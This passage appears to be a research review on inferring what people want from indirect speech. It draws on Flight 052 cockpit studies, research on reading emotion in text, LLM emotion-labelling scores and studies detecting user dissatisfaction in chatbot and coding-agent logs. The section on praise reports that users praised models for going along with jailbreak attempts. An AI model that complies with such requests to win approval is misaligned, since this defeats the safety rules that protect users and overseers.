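People do this so quickly that they rarely notice any steps. The inference is easy here because the speaker nearly names the act. "We're running out of fuel" is harder because it gives a reason to act without specifying the action. A controller might correctly infer that the pilot wants something done about his fuel and still have to choose between letting the plane leave the holding pattern, sending it to another airport, and clearing everyone else out of its way. An agent faces the same difficulty with the board-call remark.

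### Softened speech in eight accidents

Goguen, Linde and Murphy also measured mitigation, which means softening a message, as callers to British doctors did even when they were seriously ill. They coded 1,725 speech acts in the English cockpit transcripts of eight airline accidents. A speech act is roughly a single utterance classed by what it does, such as requesting or reporting. Their scale had four levels. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" has low mitigation, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" has high mitigation. The fourth level, aggravation, covers the same order with swearing. Six airline professionals rated 31 utterances and agreed with the researchers 80.1% of the time, just meeting the usual 80% standard.

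The researchers developed their hypotheses on two transcripts, tested them on the other six, and then pooled all eight where their rules allowed it. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were really no such difference.

| What Goguen and colleagues found | Speech acts | p |
|---|---|---|
| Crew members softened requests to superiors more than requests to subordinates | 254 | 0.022 |
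| They softened requests less once the whole crew recognised a problem | 278 | 0.047 |
| They softened requests less once the whole crew recognised an emergency | 278 | 0.0003 |
| New topics that nobody else took up were more softly worded than those that someone did | 266 | 0.0064 |
| Suggestions that the captain did not adopt were more softly worded than those he did | 62 | 0.008 |

The last result suggests, but not strongly, that hinting gets good advice ignored. The 62 suggestions came from only a few crews, and the two transcripts used to form the hypotheses showed no clear effect by themselves. A first officer who doubts his own idea will also tend to word it softly, and a captain may have good reason to turn down doubtful ideas. In that case, the soft wording was an accurate sign that the advice was doubtful. Goguen and colleagues acknowledged that accident transcripts can't show whether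 plainer speech would improve a crew's performance, and proposed simulator experiments to find out.

Goguen and colleagues found that people speak more plainly in an emergency, but Flight 052 fits that pattern badly. The captain knew he had an emergency and said so, yet the first officer's last request still ended in "please". Goguen and colleagues left out conversations between pilots and controllers, so their finding may not hold when the listener is a stranger on the ground.

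### Rank, culture and stress

Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots how they would correct a colleague's mistake. In the first experiment reported in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, 157 American pilots read eight short descriptions of such mistakes and wrote down what they would say. In one, the other pilot is flying towards a storm. A command would be "Turn 30° right", and a hint would be "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is an echo on the weather radar). Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted, though both groups wanted the same result.

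Higher risk made both groups more direct. Captains' commands rose from 47% to 63% of their requests. First officers' combined share of commands, suggestions and statements such as "I think we need to deviate right about now" rose from 24% to 47%, but hints remained their most common choice. So a junior person's hint isn't good evidence that the danger is small. The pilots were writing at leisure, with nobody in danger, which may have made them braver or more polite than they would be in the air.

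Fischer and Orasanu then gave the same task to 376 pilots from three European countries. The gap between ranks was smaller than among the Americans, which surprised the researchers because American crews had appeared less hierarchical in attitude surveys. In one country, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high, while in another they hardly changed. A comparison with 28 female American pilots found that rank mattered more than gender. The surveys had asked pilots whether they agreed with general statements about questioning a captain, and their answers poorly predicted the words they would choose. An agent that used a user's nationality to guess how directly they speak could easily go wrong in the same way.

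In one of the experiments, 63 pilots rated different ways of correcting a mistake, and captains judged first officers' hints to be more effective than their commands. Captains and first officers both rated "we need to" statements highly, and any message scored higher when it included a reason. But Fischer and Orasanu had told the pilots to imagine that they had just made the mistake described, so the pilots already knew what each hint referred to. Fischer and Orasanu also defined the most effective message as one that suited the problem and maintained good relations in the crew. The ratings therefore show that pilots like tactful corrections, but not that a captain who hasn't noticed a problem will understand a hint about it.

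Fischer and Orasanu describe a captain who did not act on such hints. Before his Air Florida jet crashed into the Potomac River in 1982, the first officer remarked several times on ice and icicles and called de-icing "a losing battle", but did not ask the captain to stop. They point out that a listener may take an indirect remark at face value or mistake its politeness for indecision. Both happened to some extent on Flight 052. The early controllers took "priority" to mean a way out of the holding pattern, and the last one was reassured by a calm voice.

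Rank doesn't easily explain why the first officer of Flight 052 didn't declare an emergency, since his captain had ordered him to. He may have been deferring to the controllers instead, or he may have thought he had said enough. Cookson (2015), in *We Need Priority Please*, suggests that national, professional and airline culture, along with stress, may all have led him to soften the message, and that poor English alone doesn't account for it. Cookson offers these as hypotheses, and a single accident can't separate their effects. The NTSB concluded that the first officer spoke English well enough for controllers to understand him, but it believed that the captain's own English was too limited for him to check what the first officer said. The United Nations' aviation agency later cited the crash in support of a worldwide language programme for pilots and controllers (Cookson, 2020, *Very unhappy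 at two thousand feet*).

### Plain speakers or suspicious listeners

Two lessons people draw from the crash were already official policy in 1990: speakers should say what they need, and listeners should treat a worrying hint as urgent.

Pilots who could not accept any undue delay were to report "minimum fuel", a warning that gave them no priority. If they needed priority to land safely, they were to declare an emergency and report their remaining fuel in minutes. They could also say "Mayday" three times, or "pan-pan" three times if the danger was less immediate. Controllers were to treat a situation as an emergency whenever they were "in doubt" about whether it was one, according to the handbook that the NTSB quotes.

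The board's final report listed a lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing causes. One member, Christopher Hart, dissented on this point because "Mayday" and "Emergency" already existed and would have worked. Some evidence supports the majority. A Boeing bulletin advised crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had got the impression from Boeing's training that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The first officer may have believed that he was using the proper phrase. That can explain what he said at 8:44, but it is a weaker excuse after 9:24, when his captain had given him the right word twice.

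In the 1990 letter, the board wrote that further questions from any one of the controllers might have revealed the emergency. By 1991 it had concluded that they acted properly on the information they had, though it still thought questions might have cleared up the confusion. Another member, Jim Burnett, voted against adopting the report because he thought it did not deal adequately with air traffic control, including the tower's failure to pass on the remark about fuel.

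Both policies depend on somebody noticing a doubt. Each controller had a plausible interpretation, so none of them applied the rule about doubtful cases. The crew thought the controllers had understood them, so they saw less need for stronger words. Requiring an agent to ask whenever it is unsure has the same weakness, because an agent that has settled on a plausible but wrong reading won't be unsure.

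Controllers could avoid some of these failures by acting on much weaker suspicions. If missing an emergency is a thousand times as bad as moving a plane up the queue unnecessarily, the formula that Zhang and colleagues use implies that a controller should move the plane up once the probability of an emergency reaches about 0.1%. But other planes were waiting that night, and giving one priority delayed the rest. If controllers had moved up every crew that mentioned fuel, priority would soon have meant very little. The crash also doesn't show how many similar remarks turn out to be harmless, since nobody investigates the flights that land safely. Asking a question takes a few seconds and delays no one else, so it makes sense to ask on much weaker evidence than rearranging the queue would require.

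Yet the last controller did ask about fuel. He asked whether a plan he had already made was fine, which made it easy to say yes, much as "anything else?" makes it easy for a patient to say no. The reply, "I guess so", is also how people often agree when they would rather not. By then it may have been too late for a better answer to help, because the engines began to fail six minutes later. The better opportunity was at 8:46, some 47 minutes before the crash, when the first officer said that they could no longer reach Boston. The controller had just asked "how long can you hold" and been given a number, but nobody asked the more important question of how many minutes of flying the plane had left.

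An agent halfway through the quarterly report could make the last controller's mistake by asking, "Is it all right if I finish the divisional tables first?" A busy user may well type "sure, I guess". If the agent instead asks, "What time do you need this, and what will you use it for?", it gets a deadline to compare with its estimate of the work left, and it may learn that the board only wants one page.

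## How well people and models read emotion in text

The last controller to speak to Flight 052 heard a calm voice, which misled him. An agent in a chat window usually has only the words. To act on a user's mood, it first has to judge that mood correctly, and neither people nor language models do this as well as one might expect.

### Sarcasm by e-mail

Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, had pairs of students send each other short statements about everyday subjects such as campus food. Some statements were serious and others sarcastic, and the partner had to tell which were which. Some pairs used e-mail and others spoke. Both groups of senders expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time. Listeners were right about 73% of the time and e-mail readers about 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

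Kruger and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, by which they mean difficulty setting aside one's own point of view. Someone who types "I love the food here" sarcastically hears the sarcasm while typing and forgets that the reader sees only the words. In another of their five experiments, people e-mailed jokes to one another and greatly overestimated how funny the recipients would find them.

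If people write to agents in the same way, a user who answers a draft with "great, more tables" may believe they have complained. When the agent then adds more tables, the user will think it ignored the complaint.

Later researchers have mostly changed the design rather than repeating it. *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* reports three e-mail experiments in which both writers and readers were more confident than their accuracy justified. Knowing the other person may not help much. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate.

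The main challenge comes from *I get u* by Pollmann and Roos (2025), who thought that laboratory sarcasm between students was a poor guide to ordinary messages. They asked people to find a real text in which a friend had replied to an invitation, and to rate how positive it seemed from 1 to 9. The friend then rated how positive they had meant it to be. Across 171 pairs, senders' ratings averaged 7.39 and receivers' 7.25. A second study of 61 work and college e-mails also found almost no difference. Pollmann and Roos conclude that people interpret the tone of everyday messages correctly.

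Their data do count against the popular belief that text generally comes across as colder than the writer intended. They are weaker evidence that readers get individual messages right, because ratings that are too high and too low can cancel out in the average. The correlation between senders' and receivers' ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for e-mails, and the spread of the ratings implies that the two people in a texting pair typically differed by one or two points. Most of the messages were friendly, which lowers the correlation and leaves few cases in which a misreading would have mattered. Each receiver had to ask the sender to take part, so people probably didn't choose messages from a quarrel.

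*Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages* (Holtgraves, 2022) helps to reconcile these results. Students wrote text messages to convey 22 emotions without naming them, and other students tried to identify each one. Readers who supplied their own word were right 20% of the time, though the scoring was strict and counted "mad" as wrong when the answer was "angry". Readers who chose from a list were right 50% of the time, against 5% by chance. When they were wrong, they nearly always picked another emotion of the same valence (pleasant or unpleasant), so they got the valence right in about 95% of cases.

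Some of this success must be due to the set-up, because each reader saw a description of the situation, such as a friend having just landed a dream job after a year out of work, and could have guessed that the message would be happy before reading it. Still, people seem to be good at telling whether a message is pleasant and much worse at telling which unpleasant emotion it expresses. An agent needs to know which emotion it is, because a worried user may need the report sooner, while a disappointed one may need a better report. The senders' confidence was also unrelated to whether readers understood them, so a user who is sure their feelings are clear may be wrong.

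### What an emotion label records

To measure how well anyone reads emotion in text, researchers need a correct answer to compare each reading with. This label can record what the writer felt, what readers think the writer felt, or what readers themselves feel. When a user types "ok, the board call moved to 3", the user may be relieved, and readers may think the user is anxious but feel nothing themselves. The senders in the e-mail experiments supplied a fourth kind of label, the tone they meant to convey. That tone can differ from what a person feels, as when an irritated colleague writes a polite reply.

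An agent trying to work out what a user needs would want to know what the user felt. Most datasets instead record what readers think the writer felt, because researchers can collect existing messages and pay people to label them. The difference matters because readers' labels often don't match the writers' own.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares customers' reports of their own emotions with the labels three outsiders gave the same messages. The setting was customer service, which is fairly close to an agent's work, and a hidden person played the part of an automated system (the Wizard of Oz technique). Agreement between customer and outsider averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

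*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own emotion labels with those chosen by other people and by language models. The researchers asked 123 American social media users to submit 729 of their own posts and label each one from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. In the table, precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the writer also chose, recall is the share of the writer's labels that the annotator also chose, and F1 combines the two. All three are averages over the emotions.

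| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed from the author on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. Their lead over human readers came from finding more of the writers' emotions, though the emotions they named were no more likely to be right. On average, about six in ten of their labels were ones the writer had not chosen. A researcher sorting posts may accept that in order to find more emotions, but an agent that acted on each label would often respond to feelings the user had not reported.

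The writers' own labels are not perfect either. They labelled each post up to a year after writing it, and were asked which emotions it expressed, which is not quite the same as what they had felt. Some labels looked careless, but many of the mismatches are easy to understand. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which few strangers could have inferred from the words. Others used emotional language and labelled the post "neutral".

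### When the annotators disagree

People who read the same text often see different emotions in it. GoEmotions, one of the most widely used emotion datasets, consists of 58,011 English comments from Reddit. Three to five people labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the annotators chose the same emotion for 13.6% of the comments. They partly agreed on 80.0%, and no two of them shared a label on 6.3%.

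A model's accuracy score usually depends on a single correct answer for each text, often the majority's. If two annotators find a comment annoyed and a third finds it amused, a model that answers "amusement" gets no credit, even though one annotator agreed with it. For a rough estimate of how well a person would score, suppose that every comment had three annotators who each chose one label, and that partial agreement always meant two against one. An annotator picked at random would then match a majority answer on about 67% of the comments (all of the 13.6% with full agreement, plus two thirds of the 80.0% with partial agreement). This figure favors the annotator, whose own vote counts toward the majority.

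A model that scores 65% on such a test might be reading comments about as well as a person does. A model that scores 90% would be better than most people at predicting the majority's opinion, which is useful, but the score would not show that it was right about what the writers felt. People agree more when the categories are fewer and broader, and every score goes up. An accuracy figure for "emotion recognition" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the number of categories, the kind of label and how often people agreed.

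### Scores in English, Hindi and Emakhuwa

The largest recent contest in reading emotion from text, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, had more than 700 registered participants and datasets in over 30 languages. Its organisers, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), asked for the emotion that most people would believe the speaker might have felt. Annotators fluent in the language marked each text for joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, and a text could have more than one. An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was above 0.5.

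The best average F1 score was 0.901 in Russian, 0.823 in English, 0.709 in Chinese, 0.461 in Yoruba, 0.386 in Swahili and 0.325 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The team Pai, which combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several smaller models, came first in 20 of the 28 languages in the main track. All of those models are now old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gaps.

These figures depend partly on how the sentences were collected, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well models understand each language. The top score, 0.926, was in Hindi, where annotators wrote many of the sentences themselves after the organisers asked for emotive ones on a topic such as family. People who are trying to write an emotional sentence tend to make the emotion obvious. Even the organisers' simple baseline, a small model trained on the contest's data, got 0.855 in Hindi, more than the winner got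 in English. The low scores are harder to explain. The Swahili training set was larger than the English one, so a shortage of labelled examples in the contest can't be the whole reason for the low Swahili score. An agent that reads moods well enough in English could be close to useless at reading them in Swahili, and a user writing in Swahili would have no way of knowing.

A 2026 contest compared systems' estimates of writers' emotions with the writers' own ratings. American service-industry workers answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words, and rated their valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how activated or calm they were). *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with the best overall result. The researchers gave GPT-5 some labelled examples, asked it to choose a word for each writer's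 feeling, and converted those words into numbers. The resulting estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal.

These results are good for the field, and the organisers' baseline reached only 0.557 and 0.299. But a correlation of 0.667 still leaves more than half of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, and the writers were trying to describe their feelings, unlike someone who tells an agent that a call has moved. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a better one might do better on the essays, but no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the message.

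The same contest asked teams to predict how a writer's feelings would change by the next entry. The text helped little with this. In development tests, the best system from Hryhoryeva and colleagues ignored the text and used only the writer's recent ratings, with a small adjustment for each person. An agent normally has no such ratings. To predict whether a user will grow impatient during a long task, it would do better to rely on the state of the task than on the tone of the last message.

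### Models that find too much disapproval

There is some evidence that models tend to see too much emotion in text, especially displeasure. If an agent's errors all lean that way, it will repeatedly make the same mistake, rather than sometimes missing a mood and sometimes imagining one.

Inoshita and colleagues gave 2,000 GoEmotions comments to four models and asked each model about each comment 40 times. They compared how often the models and the human annotators chose each emotion. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points. A plus sign means the model chose the emotion more often than people did.

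| Emotion | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 |
| Annoyance | +9.7 | +10.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Anger | +7.2 | +4.4 | +13.2 | +1.9 |
| Gratitude | −0.6 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.7 |
| Neutral | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 |

Part of the excess may come from how the labels were counted. The annotators' shares add up to 100% for each comment, but the models' apparently do not, since the differences for GPT-5.4-mini across all 28 categories add up to about +57 points instead of zero. The models were instructed to select every emotion that applied, and they seem to have selected freely. The counting can't explain why GPT-5.4-mini and Llama chose "neutral" so much less often than people did, so that gap is better evidence that they read too much emotion into the comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "neutral" only slightly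 less often than people did, and Qwen3-8B chose it more often. These are all small models, so the table doesn't show how the largest current ones behave.

When Hryhoryeva and colleagues asked models for numerical ratings, the models also tended to pick strong values, so the team told them to choose the weakest value that the text supported. Developers could easily give an agent the same instruction. An agent's most likely false alarm is mistaking a user's brevity for disapproval. For example, "No, the other file" is a correction, but a model inclined to find disapproval may take it as a complaint about all its work so far.

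A biased reader can still be useful if it knows when it is unsure. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, an agent that overestimates how likely the user is to want a step will take it too often. Inoshita and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing two kinds of uncertainty. They measured how divided the annotators were over each comment with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

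where pₖ is the share of choices that went to emotion k. If everyone chooses the same emotion, H is 0, and if the choices split evenly between two emotions, it is 1. They calculated the same quantity from each model's 40 answers. If models were unsure about the comments that divide people, the two sets of numbers would rise and fall together, but the correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that had been through training on GoEmotions itself, reached 0.47.

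Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers is therefore a poor way to find out how uncertain a reading is, because the model can keep giving the same answer about a comment that people would disagree on. Inoshita and colleagues also tried using comments with known labels to correct the models' answers afterwards. The best method brought three of the four models 12% to 14% closer to the human pattern, but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. RoBERTa was still much closer to that pattern, though it had the advantage of being trained to predict the opinions of the same pool of annotators.

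The models did best when the wording made the emotion explicit. Their labels matched people's fairly well for gratitude and love, which often come with the words "thanks" or "love", but poorly for nervousness, approval and realisation, which a reader has to infer from the situation. On a second dataset, which used ratings instead of categories, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 for valence but only 0.34 for arousal. This weakness matters for an agent because a user under time pressure may be tense without being displeased, and the agent would need to notice that tension after the remark about the board call.

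### Scowls and one-letter replies

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made a more basic objection to reading emotion from outward signs. They reviewed the research on faces and found that the usual matches, such as a scowl for anger and a smile for happiness, are unreliable. People often don't make the expected face. On average, they scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry. The same face also goes with other states, and someone may scowl because they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. These patterns also vary between cultures and situations.

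Their evidence concerns faces and doesn't transfer directly to writing, because a writer can say outright that they are angry about the formatting. The European Union's AI Act also separates the two, since its rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data such as faces and voices. The argument does apply to indirect signs in text, such as a missing greeting or a sudden run of capitals, because angry users don't always show these signs and a contented user in a hurry may show all of them.

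The usual reply is that people read faces and messages in context, which settles most of the doubt. Barrett and her colleagues would agree that context matters, since they object to systems that rely on the face alone. In text, missing context explains some errors. Li and colleagues found that many of the posts outsiders misread came from Reddit discussions and were separated from the comments they answered. Pollmann and Roos cite a work e-mail telling all staff to work at least two Sundays a month, which looks merely administrative until one learns that the recipient goes to church on Sundays.

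Context can also mislead, because a reader who already expects trouble will find it in a very short message. In another example that Pollmann and Roos repeat, someone replies "K", and the other person asks whether they are mad. The sender isn't mad and is puzzled by the question, which turns out to be based only on the "K".

Unlike most annotators, an agent has a record of the work. If a test has just failed for the third time and the user types "great", the agent has good reason to suspect sarcasm. Much of the evidence comes from the failed test, and the agent would have the same reason if the user had typed "ok". General background about the user seems to add less. When Li and colleagues told the models each author's age, gender and race, the scores barely changed. In development tests for the 2026 contest, examples of a writer's own earlier entries helped only marginally more than examples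 from other people, although they may have helped more with arousal in the final test.

### From a feeling to a wish

Even if an agent correctly detects that a user is angry, it must still infer what the user now wants done. A user who writes "THIS IS STILL NOT DONE" while the agent is on page 25 of the quarterly report may want it to finish faster, send what it has, or stop. Or the user may be angry with a colleague who promised the figures last week, and want only the report they asked for. Anger is consistent with all of these, so the agent couldn't choose between them from the emotion alone, even if it detected emotion perfectly.

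Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Let A be the event that the user is angry and C the event that they want a different document. Then

P(C) = P(C | A) · P(A) + P(C | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the agent is 80% sure the user is angry, and that a third of angry users at this stage want a different document, compared with 5% of other users. The probability that this user wants one is then about 28%. If the agent were certain the user was angry, the probability would rise only to 33%, still far short of the 90% threshold for silently replacing the report. Better emotion recognition can't raise it further, because anger is only weakly linked to wanting a different document. Similarly, companies that search chat logs for frustrated users may learn that people are unhappy without learning what would have satisfied them.

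Information about the wish itself would raise the figure. "Nobody is going to read forty pages" is a strong reason to propose a shorter document, and it is about as strong from a cheerful user as from a furious one, so the agent can respond to it without deciding how the user feels. If the user writes "THIS IS STILL NOT DONE", the agent can say when the report will be ready, offer to send the finished pages now, and leave the report's length alone until the user mentions it.

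## Detecting dissatisfied users in chat logs and in Claude Code

An agent that can't tell how a user feels can still look at what the user does next. Someone who is happy with a result usually moves on, while someone who isn't may repeat the request, correct it or stop the agent. Signs like these, which users give without being asked for a rating, are called implicit feedback. Companies are interested in them because few users rate replies when asked. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) puts the share who do at 1–3%.

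### Five types of implicit feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for implicit feedback in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, so many of its users were testing the models. WildChat comes from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their conversations. Its users were more often doing everyday tasks.

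The researchers sorted users' messages with a scheme from an earlier study. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of feedback | What a user might write about the quarterly report | What it suggests about the task goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "By 'the report' I mean the one for the board" | The agent may have misunderstood it from the start |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | "That's not right" | Very little |
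| Pointing out an error with a correction | "Revenue should be in euros" | Probably unchanged, with one detail wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Where does the 4% come from?" | Probably unchanged, with something missing |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | Probably unchanged, unless the user is being sarcastic |

The scheme counts everything except praise as negative feedback and has no separate type for a user who now wants something else. A request to cut the report to one page would probably count as a correction, as would the request for euros, though only the request for a shorter report changes the task's goal.

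Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact type of feedback. So people can agree fairly well on whether a user is reacting to the last reply. But both labellers were outsiders to the conversations, so this doesn't show that the users would have agreed with them.

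Feedback was common, especially late in a conversation. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. These rates are too high to apply to chatbot use in general. Earlier researchers had already found feedback in each of the LMSYS conversations, and many people who are satisfied with a first reply never send a second message. Liu and colleagues also define feedback broadly. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, though the user may just be taking the next step.

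Wang and colleagues report much lower figures for 88,920 WildChat conversations, with dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in 5%. GPT-4 labelled the conversations using SPUR, a method in which the model develops its own scoring criteria from conversations that users have rated. These figures are rough too. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) tried SPUR and other automatic methods and concluded that they capture satisfaction poorly in multi-turn conversations.

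### A detector worse than flagging everything

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label more conversations than they could read themselves. On the fully annotated conversations, about four in ten of its flags were wrong (61% precision), and it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback (36% recall).

The detector's precision of 61% is lower than a program would get by flagging every message, because about 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback. Such a program would also miss no feedback. The published scores are somewhat inconsistent, too. The detector scored 55% at telling praise, complaints and neutral messages apart, but only 42% at the easier task of detecting whether a message contained any feedback. The easier task can't have the lower score if both tests used the same answers and the same grading, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

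GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new, but a company that wants to check every message has a strong reason to use one like it.

### Why praise was a poor sign of quality

Praise was rare. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, according to software that scores text for toxicity. When Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request.

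They also scored prompts on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise had an average score of 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. Many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and the user praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained a model on this praise could reward it for obeying requests it should refuse.

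In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, at 0.33 against 0.31. Some of those users may have been pleased by a good answer to a demanding question. The comparison is also shaky in both collections because the automatic detector chose the examples. In the hand-labelled test, only about a quarter of the messages it flagged as praise were actually praise. The conversations that the researchers read themselves are better evidence.

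For an agent working on the report, a simpler reason for caution is that a user who says "Great, thanks" after the first ten pages may like them, or may have what they need and be happy for the agent to stop.

### Users who labelled their own dissatisfaction

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users themselves, rather than outsiders, had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to find the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

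The researchers scored each detector on how well it ranked the messages from most to least suspicious. The score is roughly the average precision going down the list. A random order would score 17.8, GPT-5.1 reading only the user's message scored about 26, and the best detector, a small model trained on these conversations, scored about 33. An agent that relied on either detector would often be wrong.

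Some signs of dissatisfaction were slight. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and answered the chatbot's attempt with "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, disliked the result, and typed "5 more". GPT-5.1 made the opposite kind of mistake when a user pasted a line of code that had little to do with the previous reply and the model took the change of topic for dissatisfaction.

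Detectors that search for unusual messages improved when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. The best detector's score rose from 20 to 33. A sudden change in how someone writes may therefore be a better sign of dissatisfaction than the words alone. The comparison did not help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, and the same behaviour could mean different things. A Polish user who repeated a request almost word for word was dissatisfied, but a Japanese user who wrote, in effect, "No, the one on television now" had not marked the reply as dissatisfying. Each of these languages had only 6 to 26 conversations, so the differences could come from individual users.

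The agent can act on "SHORTER" without a detector, because the user has said what to change. It can also supply five more uses for a brick without knowing whether the user liked the last ten, though a thoughtful assistant might guess that the list was dull and try a different kind of idea. Knowing that the user is dissatisfied is most useful when the message doesn't say what should change. Saito and colleagues found that short messages were hard to interpret without the earlier conversation.

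### Corrections and interruptions in coding sessions

Coding agents leave fuller records than chatbots, because logs show the files an agent edited as well as what the user wrote. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3%.

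"Pushback" here includes correcting the agent, rejecting its work and reporting that something is broken. It also includes changes of mind, since the labelling instructions give "actually, let's do X instead" as an example of a correction. The figure therefore combines agents' mistakes with users' new wishes, though a separate count suggests that new wishes are the smaller part. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers" if they changed the overall goal during a session. For example, one user first wanted to hide a command and then wanted to remove it. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected how the agent pursued it.

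Language models assigned these labels, with mixed accuracy. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the small model used to estimate the pushback rate was right on 79. If all its errors were in the same direction, the true rate could be about 21 points higher or lower. GPT-5.4 was right on 83 but cost too much to run on every message. Both models were well below the 94% agreement between two people labelling separately. The model that sorted users into types was right 69 times out of 100.

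*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a capable model can report user pushback that a second check rejects. GPT-5.4 read 20,574 sessions, including some from an early release of SWE-chat, and picked out 29,896 episodes in which it judged that a developer had pushed back against the agent. A second pass checked each episode against the conversation and kept only 54%. Human checkers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. In some of the discarded episodes, the agent had done something GPT-5.4 considered inappropriate, but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Smaller models had similarly found disapproval in Reddit comments where people saw none.

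In 27% of the remaining episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading more content as the visitor scrolled. In 44% of these misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. A user who corrects a misreading is explaining what they wanted all along, so the agent should change its plan without assuming that the user has changed their mind.

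*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, makes this distinction more carefully. Its definition of pushback covers users who correct, interrupt or redirect the agent because of what it did, but excludes users who "add information the agent could not have had". The judge is also instructed not to go by tone alone. Under these rules, "ok, the board call moved to 3" would not be pushback, even if it meant that the user no longer wanted the full report. Even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction could miss this message, because the user may have no complaint about the agent's work.

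Agents can also mishandle changes that users don't mention. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models with messages that conflicted with a user's earlier request, without the user pointing out the conflict. The models tended to follow the latest message and ignore the conflict. Even when asked to look for conflicts, they classed many of these messages as ordinary conversation.

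### Failures that draw no complaint

Users often don't react when something goes wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to examine 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in about 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. A system that detected only complaints, corrections and angry words would have caught 12% of the failures, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

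The 79% should be interpreted cautiously because most of these conversations had only one request and one reply. The user left without responding, as satisfied users also do, and a model later classified the answer as a failure. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures fell from about 42% to under 10%, which is informative. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but that is not informative because users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

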